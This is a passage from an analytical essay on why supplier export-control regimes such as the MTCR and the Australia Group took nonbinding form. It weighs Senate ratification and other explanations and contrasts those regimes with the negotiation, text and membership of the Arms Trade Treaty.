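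Much of Speier's essay therefore argues against a treaty open to all states. A binding agreement among the original seven would have excluded the recipients who might demand compensation and the hostile outsiders who might delay the talks. It would still have faced the problem of writing discretion into law, and perhaps the problem of implied permission. Speier does not explain why the seven could not have signed a short text making their promise to refuse Category I exports legally binding. He discusses ratification only as a source of further delay and as a stage at which concern about commercial secrets would cause resistance, and he does not mention the Senate's two-thirds vote.

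### Three plans for a missile treaty

All three treaty plans Speier examines appeared after the MTCR was announced, so its founders never had to choose between them and the regime.

| Plan | What it would have banned | Main gaps, according to Speier |
|---|---|---|
| Global INF, from 1989 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, in all countries | Many systems the MTCR controls, including those with ranges of 300 to 500 km |
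| Zero Ballistic Missiles, 1992 | All ballistic missiles everywhere | Cruise missiles, space launchers and research rockets |
| Canadian plan, 1995 | Ground-launched ballistic missiles with ranges of 300 to 5,500 km | Cruise missiles and space launchers |

The Soviet government supported a global INF treaty, as did some Americans. Speier cites newspaper columns by Kenneth Adelman, who had headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for most of the MTCR negotiations. The treaty's appeal was that it would have imposed the same ban on every country, while the MTCR let its members keep missiles that they would not sell. But a treaty covering everything on the MTCR's list would have required the great powers to give up conventional missiles and some missile defences, and Speier thought they would refuse.

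Zero Ballistic Missiles went further and would have been easier to verify. If every ballistic missile were illegal, no country could pass off a forbidden missile test as a permitted one. The plan's American proponents also offered space-launch technology to every country that joined. This offer is the clearest support for Speier's prediction about compensation, because they proposed it before any recipient state began bargaining.

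Canada's plan deserves the most weight because Canada had helped to found the MTCR. In 1995 a Canadian official said the solution lay in "enduring rules of international law, not technical fixes or ad hoc responses". He named the MTCR as one of these ad hoc responses, which he said were not long-term answers. Canada chose the MTCR's figure of 300 kilometres, which would have avoided the gap between 300 and 500 kilometres that worried Speier. The Canadians said they left out cruise missiles because they had to stick to what was "doable". The plan also left out space launchers, to avoid discriminating between countries.

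Speier agrees with Canada that a treaty is more durable and can provide for enforcement, and that recipient states are more likely to support rules they helped to write. He disagrees about what suppliers would have to give up to get a treaty. Canada's omission of space launchers supports his view, because the regime's founders had spent a year and a half closing that gap.

Ozga, who was outside government, wanted any reformed regime to include a legally binding instrument with clear export guidelines and a way to settle disputes over their meaning. But she recognized that renegotiation would take a long time and might fail, and that a binding text could give legal approval to controls some members already considered too lenient. In October 2021 Russia, then chairing the MTCR, called for experts to begin talks on a binding global missile treaty, but Alberque and Wright found no enthusiasm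 among the other members.

### How far to trust the negotiator

Speier wrote a longer account of the talks in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995), with a grant from the US Institute of Peace and the Carnegie Endowment. It covers the bargaining inside the US government and the compromises with the other six governments. Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the MTCR from 1991 to 2006, warns in a later foreword that it reflects Speier's perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department".

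Speier shows the same dislike in the essay, where he blames a "Brazil lobby" within the government for trying to weaken the regime and the State Department for approving technical help to the VLS. He had helped to build the regime and thought his own government was now undoing it, which gave him a motive to make every alternative look dangerous. But he had no obvious motive to invent the founders' dislike of a CoCom-style bureaucracy, and that dislike fits what Kissinger had promised France ten years earlier. The six other governments may have had different reasons from the Pentagon's. French, Italian and West German files might show why those three founders avoided even a formal statement.

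Van Diepen thinks any new nonproliferation arrangements in the near to medium term are "much more likely" to be nonbinding coalitions of willing states than formal treaties. He is predicting what governments will accept and does not claim that such coalitions work better. He too spent much of his career on the MTCR, but his prediction fits the cool response to the Russian proposal.

### An Australian meeting that became a group

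After the UN's findings on Iraq in 1984, several governments began requiring export licences for chemicals that could be used to make chemical weapons. According to the Australia Group's *History*, the controls varied from country to country and buyers were soon trying to get round them. In April 1985 Australia proposed that the governments with such controls meet to compare them. These governments and the European Commission held the Group's first meeting in Brussels that June and agreed that the effort was worth continuing.

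The governments already had their own export laws and met to make them more alike, so no one had to choose a legal form for that. The name "Australia Group" came later. The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, from about 1999, calls it an "informal arrangement" whose participants take on no legally binding obligations and whose effectiveness depends "solely" on their commitment and their national measures. Neither account mentions anyone suggesting a treaty among suppliers in 1985, but both are brief official histories written long afterwards, so the omission is weak evidence that no one did.

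The most likely explanation is that these governments were already working for a treaty. Negotiators in Geneva were drafting a convention to ban chemical weapons worldwide, but technical disputes had delayed them, and Iraq was using the weapons in the meantime. An informal group could act at once without competing with the Geneva talks. Some of the same people worked on both the group and the convention. The historian David Lee, in Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, writes that the Australian defence scientist Bob Mathews drew up the group's first list of chemicals in 1985. A few years later Mathews drafted the convention's technical annexes, including its schedules of chemicals and the provisions for revising them.

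### Why the group outlived its purpose

If the group was a substitute for a treaty, it should have had less to do once the treaty was concluded, and its members initially suggested that it would. On 6 August 1992, as the Geneva talks were ending, they promised to review their export restrictions "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties that fully complied with the convention. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a September 1993 editorial, described the group as "only a stop-gap" and argued that if the convention created enough confidence, surveillance would be sufficient without measures that inhibited peaceful trade.

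British ministers were more guarded. In November 1992 an MP asked what would happen to the group once governments had signed the convention. Douglas Hogg replied that members would review its work for consistency with the treaty, but that Britain would seek to "maintain effective controls" (Hansard 1992). The August 1992 pledge was compatible with both positions because it did not specify who would decide whether a country was complying fully.

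At its 1994 meeting in Paris, the Australia Group (1994) defended keeping export controls on the grounds that some countries had active chemical and biological weapons programmes despite the treaties. It added that Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbade parties ever to help anyone make chemical weapons, that members met this duty through export licensing, and that neglecting that duty would amount to "tacit support" for making such weapons. In October 1996, with the convention about to come into force, the Australia Group (1996) called export controls an "essential practical means" of fulfilling both the chemical and the biological treaties.

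These statements are a good argument for export controls but a weaker one for a separate group. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organisation, which could in principle have coordinated licensing for all parties. The Australia Group's *Background Paper* says only that members saw a "continuing role" for the group in harmonising national measures. It does point to work that a ban on chemical weapons could not cover, since members had also controlled biological agents and equipment since the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system.

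The group's structure suggests that the need to share intelligence privately was another reason. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, describes a regular session in which members discuss particular countries and share what they know about illicit purchasing. In an organisation open to nearly every state, the suspects would be present. Speier likewise doubts that missile suppliers could share intelligence effectively within a global regime. This explains the small, private membership better than it explains the lack of legal force, since a closed treaty would also have kept the suspects out.

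For chemicals, however, a closed treaty would have added little, because the Australia Group's members were already bound never to assist a chemical weapons programme and needed to agree only on which exports to watch. They have since given the group a permanent Australian chair, a secretariat in Canberra and several standing expert meetings, all without a treaty. The MTCR's members had no comparable duty, because no treaty forbade the sale of missiles in general, and they would have had to create any legal obligation themselves.

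## Was ratification the obstacle? Treaty votes and counts of agreements

It is doubtful that the regimes took their legal form because American presidents could not get a treaty through the Senate, although this is the most familiar explanation. It holds only if senators would probably have rejected a treaty on export controls when each regime began, and if presidents had no other way to make a binding agreement. But the Senate approved major security treaties by wide margins in the years when governments founded the regimes, and presidents made most of their binding agreements without a two-thirds vote.

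### Four arms treaties in the Senate

An American president signs a treaty and then sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee examines it first. If two-thirds of the senators present consent, the president may ratify it. With all 100 senators present, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, or go decades without voting on a treaty.

The full Senate never voted on SALT II. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it by only 9 votes to 6 in November 1979, and President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Its limits remained in place for several years as a political commitment, which Reagan renewed.

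The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it. The Clinton administration had put off a vote in September 1996 because it feared defeat. The Senate attached 28 conditions, one of which concerned the Australia Group. Before ratifying, the president had to certify that every member of the group had promised to maintain its export controls and regarded them as compatible with the convention. Senators therefore used the vote to protect a regime that was not based on a treaty, and evidently did not think the convention made it unnecessary.

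In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. It would also have failed under a simple majority rule, so the two-thirds requirement did not decide the outcome.

The Senate approved New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, in December 2010, eight months after the two presidents signed it. The treaty received 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed. To win over sceptical senators, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

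These cases show that ratification can be slow, expensive and uncertain. But all three votes came after Wassenaar, the youngest of the regimes, was in place, and votes from the founding years look very different.

| Regime | A Senate vote from the same period | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949) | North Atlantic Treaty, July 1949 | 82–13 |
| Zangger Committee (1971) | NPT, March 1969 | 83–15 |
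| Nuclear Suppliers Group (first meeting 1975) | Biological Weapons Convention, December 1974 | Unanimous |
| Australia Group (1985) and MTCR (1987) | INF Treaty, May 1988 | 93–5 |
| Wassenaar (1996) | START II, on long-range nuclear weapons, January 1996 | 87–4 |

Four months before negotiators settled CoCom's framework, the Senate approved a binding military alliance with most of the same countries. Two years later, Congress passed the Battle Act because it wanted a stricter embargo. A treaty to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc would probably have had plenty of support in Washington.

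The table understates how hard it was to get a treaty through the Senate, because presidents seldom submit treaties they expect the Senate to reject. Export controls also hurt American companies, which can lobby senators in a way that the targets of an arms treaty cannot. In the 1980s the wait for a vote may have discouraged officials more than the risk of defeat. After SALT II went unratified, an official planning the MTCR in 1983 had good reason to expect trouble, and could not have known that the INF Treaty would pass easily five years later.

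### Governments that could ratify more easily

If the Senate was the obstacle, governments with easier ratification procedures should have been more willing to sign a treaty. A British government can ratify without a vote in Parliament. For most of the twentieth century, it by convention laid treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons gained a legal power to delay ratification only in 2010. In Canada, the cabinet decides whether to ratify. West Germany's constitution required a federal law for treaties that regulated political relations or touched on federal legislation, but a chancellor with a majority in the Bundestag could normally pass one.

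Coalition governments had less control. In August 1954 the French National Assembly killed the European Defence Community, a treaty for a common European army that France itself had proposed. The Communist Party had won more than a quarter of the French vote in 1946, and governments in Paris rarely lasted a year. European governments therefore had reason to fear how publicity about CoCom would affect politics at home. Yet the French and Italian parliaments approved the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 over Communist opposition, so a binding security agreement was possible even in those two countries.

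Easy ratification does not seem to have made governments keener on binding texts. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes a disagreement in the 1990s over some defence memoranda that the United States had with Australia, Canada and Britain. The United States regarded the memoranda as legally binding, while the three allies regarded them as political commitments. The memoranda covered military cooperation, not export controls, but the pattern is the opposite of what the ratification argument predicts. It matches the CoCom dispute of the 1980s, when the United States wanted a treaty and the Europeans refused.

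### The route around the Senate

Presidents have long made binding agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements that the United States concluded from 1939 to 1989, the half-century in which most of the regimes began. Executive agreements therefore made up about 94% of its binding agreements in that period.

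Some executive agreements limited weapons. In 1972 President Nixon signed one with the Soviet Union that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. Kissinger had negotiated the freeze, so he knew of this procedure when he arranged the suppliers' meetings in London three years later. The United States also makes binding nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that buy its reactors and fuel, without submitting them to the Senate as treaties.

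Most of the commentators whom Bradley and colleagues survey say that a president acting alone can make a binding agreement only on matters within his own constitutional powers. The usual examples are recognising a foreign government and settling financial claims. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, so a binding promise to refuse exports would probably have needed support from a statute or a vote in both houses. By contrast, the executive branch maintains that it can make nonbinding agreements on almost any subject.

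Executive agreements were also controversial in CoCom's early years. In February 1954 the Senate fell one vote short of approving a constitutional amendment that would have allowed such agreements to become domestic law only through an act of Congress. This was a version of the Bricker amendment, which the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) lists among the origins of later laws on reporting agreements to Congress. The controversy might have led a cautious president to avoid executive agreements, although the surviving accounts of CoCom's founding point to European objections instead.

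Defenders of the ratification argument can offer several replies to the objection that presidents could have used executive agreements.

**Congress would have seen the text.** The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. Congress passed the act after a subcommittee discovered agreements on military aid and bases that the executive branch had made without Congress's knowledge. Avoiding this requirement cannot have been the motive for CoCom or the Zangger Committee, which are older than the act. It is a more plausible motive for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because Kissinger had promised France confidentiality and the members kept their guidelines secret for two years. But the government could have sent Congress a classified agreement without publishing it, and Iklé and Lord did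 not mention the Senate when they weighed the risk of publicity in 1974. The MTCR's founders published their guidelines on the day they announced the regime, so they had no text to hide from Congress.

A better reply than the first is that the American shortcut would not have spared West Germany or France a debate in parliament, because their own ratification rules applied to a binding agreement, whatever Washington called it. But this reply moves the obstacle from Washington to Europe, and it does not explain why Britain and Canada were content with a political commitment.

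Some members wanted no obligation at all, but an executive agreement would still have legally bound France and the reluctant members of CoCom. This explanation has the most support in the files, but it implies that ratification was not the main obstacle.

**Binding agreements mean more paperwork.** Since 1955 American agencies have needed the State Department's permission to start negotiating a binding agreement and again to conclude it. An official of the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that, for nonbinding documents, the department replies to an email with its approval or suggests changing "shall" to "intend to". The simpler process probably matters a good deal to regulators that make many agreements a year, but it is unlikely to have mattered to Kissinger, because he ran the State Department.

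### Counts of nonbinding agreements

Nonbinding agreements are hard to count because until recently the American government kept no central record of them. Bradley and colleagues built two databases, one of joint statements that governments issued after meetings and one of more formal nonbinding agreements. They collected public documents, sent freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty agencies, and sued three departments for records. The databases contain more than 3,000 agreements from about three decades, but leave out oral deals and exchanges of letters that produced no joint text.

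Over roughly the same period presidents sent the Senate fewer and fewer treaties.

| President | Treaties submitted to the Senate | Executive agreements a year |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | About 23 a year | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 a year | 230 |
| Obama | About 5 a year | 148 |
| Trump, first three and a half years | 5 in all | – |
| Biden, to the end of 2022 | 3 in all | – |

In 2015 a member of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty. Kerry, a former senator, said that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible". He was exaggerating, since the Senate had approved New START less than five years before, but the figures suggest that many officials had stopped trying.

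This evidence comes too late to explain the supplier regimes. Clinton's administration was still submitting about 23 treaties a year when it helped to found Wassenaar, and all the other regimes are older. The table also shows executive agreements becoming less common, which a hostile Senate cannot explain, since presidents use them to avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote. Bradley and colleagues asked officials and experts in more than a dozen other countries and found that many of those countries had also moved from binding to nonbinding agreements. Few countries have a similar voting rule, so the Senate's rule cannot be the whole cause.

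### Roger's test of domestic constraints

Roger tested directly whether obstacles at home lead governments to create informal organisations. His sample consists of 90 intergovernmental organisations that members of a group of 25 mostly rich democracies created among themselves between 1950 and 2005. He coded each one as formal or informal.

He measured domestic obstacles with an existing index of how many institutions in a country can veto a policy change. He took each founding state's score for the year of the agreement and weighted it by the size of its economy, assuming that richer states have more bargaining power. He also checked lists of negotiators to see whether they came from independent agencies or from departments under elected politicians. He then used a statistical model to estimate how each factor changed the probability that an organisation would be informal, holding the others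 constant.

| A rise of one standard deviation in | Change in the probability of an informal organisation |
|---|---|
| Independence of the negotiating agencies | About +20 points |
| Domestic constraints | About +13 points |
| Need for confidentiality | About −9 points |
| Temptation to cheat | About −15 points |

Roger's result for domestic constraints supports the ratification argument, though not very firmly. It is significant at the 5% level in his main model, but only at the 10% level in six of the seven variations he ran. He used matching, which compares organisations that are alike in other respects, to check whether independent agencies cause informality, but he did not do the same for domestic constraints. His index also counts veto points of every kind and does not measure how hard it is to ratify a treaty.

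Roger's results don't support two other explanations for the regimes' form, the need for secrecy and uncertainty about the future. Organisations with a greater need for secrecy were less likely to be informal, contrary to what most theorists expect, and uncertainty had no clear effect. But both measures are crude. He assigned the highest need for confidentiality to every organisation that dealt with security or money, and he judged uncertainty by broad subject area, which is a poor guide to how quickly a control list goes out of date.

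The supplier regimes fit Roger's model poorly. They deal with security, their members are tempted to cheat, and ministries under elected politicians negotiated most of them. In his data all three features make a formal organisation more likely, so domestic constraints would have had to outweigh them. The sample also excludes any organisation with a founder from outside the 25 countries, which rules out the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar because Moscow helped found both.

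In one of his variations, groups of states that had created informal organisations before were slightly more likely to create another. This is consistent with the view that Wassenaar's founders kept CoCom's form partly out of habit.

### What statistics can say about six regimes

No statistical test of the six regimes alone can show why states chose political commitments, because all six have that legal form and there are no treaties to compare them with. Roger makes a comparison possible by adding organisations for banking, research and many other subjects, but he has to assume that the same causes operate in all of them. Neither his study nor the American count examines arms control separately.

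The choices behind the six regimes were also linked. Suppose that any new organisation has a one-in-three chance of being informal, roughly the share that Roger found among all organisations in 2005. If the founders of each regime decided separately, the chance that all six would be informal is (1/3)⁶, or about 1 in 730, so this outcome would be strong evidence of a common cause. But if CoCom's founders made the only real choice and the later ones copied it, the chance is 1 in 3, and the pattern needs little further explanation. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since many governments belonged to every regime and some officials moved from one to the next.

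Roger's findings are still a good reason to suspect domestic obstacles when a powerful government proposes an informal body, but historians can confirm that suspicion only from the files.

### The reporting law of 2022

Until recently, a political commitment had one clear advantage over an executive agreement in Washington because the executive branch did not have to tell Congress about it. In December 2022, Congress extended the Case-Zablocki Act to important nonbinding agreements, effective September 2023. The new text in the U.S. Code, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, covers any such agreement that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, as well as any that the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests in writing.

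The State Department must send Congress the text of these agreements every month, with the legal authority for each, and publish them within 120 days after they take effect. It may send Congress classified material in a separate annex, which it does not have to publish. Agreements made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt from both requirements.

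Compliance has been patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first 18 months in *International Commitments* (2026). The State Department reported 311 unclassified agreements, 90 of them late. According to Hollis's *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026), 88 of the 311 were nonbinding. For these, the department generally relied on a single blanket statement about the president's constitutional powers, and it did not ask other agencies for the specific authority the law requires. Hollis, a law professor who used to work in the department's treaty office, thinks reporting has worsened since the audit period ended in March 2025.

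Congress still does not vote on political commitments under the law, so they keep their largest advantage. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that "transparency is not the same as consent". A hostile committee can hold hearings or try to pass legislation against an agreement, but the agreement takes effect in the meantime.

The law probably changes little for the existing regimes. Under the department's regulations, in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), documents from the regular work of multilateral groups will mostly not go to Congress if the group publishes them within 30 days. That seems to cover a routine change to a published control list.

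If the State or Commerce Department negotiated a new supplier regime, however, the founding document would very likely count as significant, and Congress would receive the text within weeks even if the members had agreed to keep it secret. An American official could no longer deny to the foreign affairs committees that an agreement existed, as Bottomley did to the House of Commons in 1950, unless the Pentagon or an intelligence agency had made the agreement under its own authority.

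## The Arms Trade Treaty: a case where states chose a treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is the closest comparison to the supplier regimes. It governs exports of conventional weapons, which Wassenaar already covered, and many of Wassenaar's members helped to write it. Yet it is legally binding, and any state may join. The UN General Assembly adopted it in April 2013, and it came into force on 24 December 2014. Its parties must refuse certain sales, such as those that would break a UN embargo or supply weapons they know would be used for genocide. United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* describes it as the first binding instrument on the subject negotiated within the UN. The League of Nations had produced only a draft, which governments never adopted.

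### Why campaigners and governments wanted binding law

The idea for the treaty came from outside government. In 1997 Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other Nobel Peace Prize winners proposed a code of conduct for arms sales. According to *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), a study by the Geneva research group Small Arms Survey, critics found the code too ambitious because a country that failed any one of its tests, such as democracy or openness about military spending, would in effect have faced an arms embargo. Campaigners redrafted the text in 2001 around obligations states had already accepted. In 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of groups working on small arms launched the Control Arms campaign for a global treaty.

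States showed little interest in the idea of an arms trade treaty until Costa Rica and Britain took it up. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, announced his government's support in September 2004. Two years later Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya drafted a General Assembly resolution. All of them except Costa Rica and Kenya had helped to found the Wassenaar Arrangement as a political commitment ten years earlier, so those five governments had no general objection to treaties or political commitments.

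Wassenaar could not do what the sponsors wanted because it had only 40 members in 2006. Weapons also reach wars through newer exporters, brokers and transit countries, most of them outside the regime. Small Arms Survey notes that some supporters wanted to hold the newer exporters to common standards so that they could not undercut states with stricter controls.

Wassenaar also had a different purpose. Its members wanted to prevent arms build-ups that could destabilise a region, while the campaigners cared about what soldiers and police did with the weapons. In 2002 Wassenaar's members adopted guidelines on small arms that mentioned human rights, but each government applied them at its own discretion.

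A binding treaty would also give outsiders a standard to use against a government. In some countries, including the Netherlands, judges can apply certain treaty provisions directly, and elsewhere a treaty can help them interpret national law. A government sued over Wassenaar could reply that it had accepted no obligation. The campaigners wanted public pressure as well as lawsuits. Control Arms' *About the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT)* calls the treaty a global norm by which other states and civil society will judge governments' actions. CoCom's members and the French officials of 1975 had wanted to avoid that kind of attention.

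### Seven years of talks and two failed conferences

In December 2006, 153 states voted for the resolution to examine whether a binding treaty was feasible and what it should cover. Twenty-four abstained, including Russia, China and India, and only the United States voted against. Experts from 28 countries met in 2008, and a working group open to all UN members followed in 2009. That October the Obama administration reversed the American position, on condition that the negotiating conference worked by consensus. The consensus rule protected the United States, but it also gave a veto to governments that wanted no treaty.

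The conference met in New York for most of July 2012. On the last day the United States asked for more time, as did Russia and several other states. The day before, 51 senators had written to President Obama to oppose the treaty, mainly because they thought it threatened American gun owners. They were more than enough to block ratification, and a presidential election was less than four months away, so domestic politics probably contributed to the delay. The episode supports the ratification argument better than anything in the regimes' files, but it came 16 years after governments founded the youngest regime.

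The General Assembly called a second conference for March 2013 and made the July draft the basis for its work. During the conference, the US Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment intended to keep the United States out of the treaty. The conference president submitted a final text in a United Nations *Draft decision* (2013) dated 27 March. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it the next day.

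Iran and North Korea complained that exporters could use the treaty to discriminate against countries they disliked, and Syria complained that it did not ban sales to rebel groups. All three governments also had more direct reasons to oppose it. Iran and North Korea were under UN arms embargoes, which the treaty would have reinforced, and Syria was buying weapons to fight a civil war.

The supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. On 2 April the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with the United States in favour and the same three states against. The 23 abstainers included Russia, China, India, Indonesia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, so several of the largest sellers and buyers of weapons withheld their support.

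If a member of a supplier regime vetoes a new control, the control's supporters can still adopt it nationally, but they cannot take the proposal to a larger body and outvote the objector.

### What the sponsors traded away

While seeking consensus, supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty made a series of concessions to important exporters and importers. When they turned to a vote instead, the General Assembly adopted the text with all of the concessions intact. Several of the governments that had won them then stayed out of the treaty.

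| Concession | Who pressed for it | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition exempt from the rules on imports, transit, brokering and reporting | Russia, the United States and others | Russia never signed; the United States signed but has renounced the treaty |
| Refusal required only for an "overriding" risk | United States | As above |
| No explicit mention of gifts and loans of weapons | China | Party since 2020 |
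| A clause protecting defence cooperation agreements | India, as a major importer | Never signed |
| Weak rules on arms brokers | Canada | Party since 2019 |

Most states that spoke about the test for refusing an export wanted the threshold to be a "substantial" risk. The United States wanted "overriding" because it thought some arms sales improved security enough to justify a risk of abuse. India feared that exporters would cite the treaty to break long-term supply contracts. Small Arms Survey reports that an earlier draft gave other agreements even more protection because it did not require them to be consistent with the treaty.

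The negotiators also dropped "technology transfer" and manufacture under foreign licence, which an early draft had listed among the activities to regulate. That left a large gap, because a country that buys a design and a production line can eventually make more weapons than it would get from any single shipment.

According to Small Arms Survey, these compromises left the treaty with "few unqualified legal obligations". Some exporters wanted to promise only what they were already doing, and small countries that made no weapons did not want to build complicated licensing systems. The negotiation fits Raustiala's argument that states trade legal force against content. It fits less well with the idea that diluting a text persuades reluctant states to join, because the United States, Russia and India obtained weaker rules and did not join.

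### How the treaty works

The treaty covers eight categories of weapons: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Each party must have a licensing system and a national control list. Exports of ammunition, and of parts in a form that allows someone to assemble a listed weapon, must also pass the treaty's main tests.

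Article 6 contains the absolute prohibitions. In the text published in ICRC's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a party may not authorise a transfer in any of these circumstances:

- It would violate a binding UN Security Council measure, in particular an arms embargo.
- It would violate another international agreement to which the state is a party.
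- The state knows at the time that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.

Only the last of these adds much, since states already had to obey embargoes and their own treaties. Its effect depends on what "knowledge" means. Switzerland circulated an interpretation under which reliable information giving substantial grounds for belief would be enough. A government that prefers a narrower reading can say that it only suspected a massacre.

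If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess it case by case:

1. Officials assess whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine it. They also assess whether anyone could use them for serious violations of the laws of war or of human rights law, for terrorism or for organised crime.
2. They consider whether any measures could reduce the risks, such as a joint programme with the buyer's government.
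3. They must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" of one of these harms remains.

Officials must also consider the risk of violence against women and children, including gender-based violence, which no earlier arms export agreement had mentioned. If new information emerges after they grant a licence, the treaty encourages them to reassess it but does not require them to.

States disagree about what the treaty means by an "overriding" risk. Suppose that officials see a 30% chance that a foreign police force will use a shipment of rifles for serious abuses, even after precautions. New Zealand has said that it reads "overriding" as "substantial", so it would probably refuse the sale. Under the Swiss interpretation, a state must refuse if the harm is more likely than not, so a 30% chance would not require refusal. Under the American interpretation, officials could approve the sale even at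 a higher risk if they thought it did enough for security. The Arabic text refers to a "high risk" and the Russian to an "absolute risk", and both are as authentic as the English, so comparing the translations does not settle the question.

Each party must report its arms exports and imports to the treaty's secretariat by 31 May every year, but may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. The treaty has no court or inspectors. Parties can take a dispute to arbitration only if both sides agree, and any party can withdraw with 90 days' notice.

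The ATT's preamble states that nothing in the treaty prevents states from adopting additional measures to further its purpose. Speier had warned that exporters would treat whatever a missile treaty did not forbid as permitted. The preamble answers this objection, though exporters can still use the argument in public.

### Weapon categories and technical lists

Brockmann explains that the technical thresholds in the regimes' lists are meant to catch the transfers that matter most while doing as little harm as possible to business. The ATT, by contrast, covers finished weapons, which are much easier to recognise.

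The ATT's categories also have some thresholds, which come from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting scheme. The Register describes a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a main gun of at least 75 millimetres. Such figures can stay useful for decades, so the treaty's drafters had less reason than Wassenaar's members to fear that a binding text would go out of date.

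They only partly avoided the problem. National definitions must cover at least what the Register covered when the treaty came into force, so later changes to the Register do not raise the minimum. In 2016 states added an explicit reference to armed drones to the Register's category for combat aircraft. Many governments already read the older wording as including such drones, but an ATT party that disagreed could point to the 2014 text. A Philippine working paper for the parties' conference in August 2026 was still proposing language on drones.

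Changing the treaty itself is slow. Parties could not propose amendments for the first six years, and their conference can now consider them only once every three years. The conference must try for consensus but can, as a last resort, adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority of the parties voting. The amendment takes effect only after a majority of all parties (60 of today's 118) have formally accepted it, and only for those that have.

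| | Arms Trade Treaty | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Political commitment |
| Main purpose | Common standards for arms transfers, less human suffering | Preventing destabilising build-ups of arms and related technology |
| Items | Eight categories of weapons, with ammunition and parts | Detailed lists of weapons and dual-use items |
| Rule on refusals | Refuse if a prohibition applies or the risk is "overriding" | Each member decides |
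| Large exporters missing | United States, Russia, Israel | China, Israel |

The treaty is binding, but its parties have found it useful to borrow technical detail from the regimes' nonbinding control lists. According to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the August conference asked a working group to continue discussing the scope of national control lists, "taking into account existing multilateral regimes and their control lists". Small Arms Survey had suggested in 2014 that Wassenaar's munitions list could help states define ammunition and components, terms the treaty leaves undefined.

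### Who joined, and who did not

The treaty needed 50 ratifications to come into force and reached that number within 16 months of opening for signature. According to Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026), it had 118 parties by August 2026, while 25 states had signed without ratifying and 52 had done neither. Participation is highest in Europe, where 93% of states are parties, and lowest in Asia, where 23% are. The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026) cites an EU statement that member states account for about a quarter of the global arms trade.

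The United States and Russia, the two largest arms exporters of the Cold War, are outside the treaty. SIPRI estimates that together they accounted for about half of the world's exports of major arms in 2020–24. In October 2026 a Russian diplomat in Geneva said that Russia did not plan to join the treaty or take part in its official meetings, as the state outlet RT reported in *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026). India has never signed, and Israel and Turkey have signed but not ratified.

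Secretary of State John Kerry signed the treaty for the United States in September 2013. President Obama did not send it to the Senate until December 2016, a few weeks before he left office, and the Senate never voted on it. In April 2019 President Trump told the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, that he was withdrawing the signature. On 18 July his government notified the UN that it did not intend to become a party. The notice still stood in August 2026. Signature had obliged the United States not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the president could end this obligation with a letter. An unratified treaty therefore gave other governments little more security than a political commitment would have.

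China, which had abstained in 2013, joined in July 2020, a year after the American notice, and presented its accession as support for multilateral cooperation. It now sits on the committee that oversees the treaty's finances and secretariat (ATT Management Committee, 2026). The treaty's open membership thus brought in a major exporter that Wassenaar lacks, but three Wassenaar members, the United States, Russia and India, remain outside the treaty.

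Ecuador, which also abstained in 2013, became the 118th party in February 2026. Ratification has been slow in other states. The Philippine Senate did not consent until January 2022, more than eight years after the treaty opened for signature, although Small Arms Survey's *Sixteen Votes and a Sponsor* records no votes against and six abstentions. The ATT Working Group on Treaty Universalization's *Co-Chairs' Report to CSP12* (2026) lists the obstacles that the Philippines described, including the legislative timetable and industry's worries about paperwork and risk assessments. Some East African governments initially feared that the reporting duty would harm national security. Only two of the 15 members of a regional small-arms body there have joined the treaty.

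### Missing reports and unpaid bills

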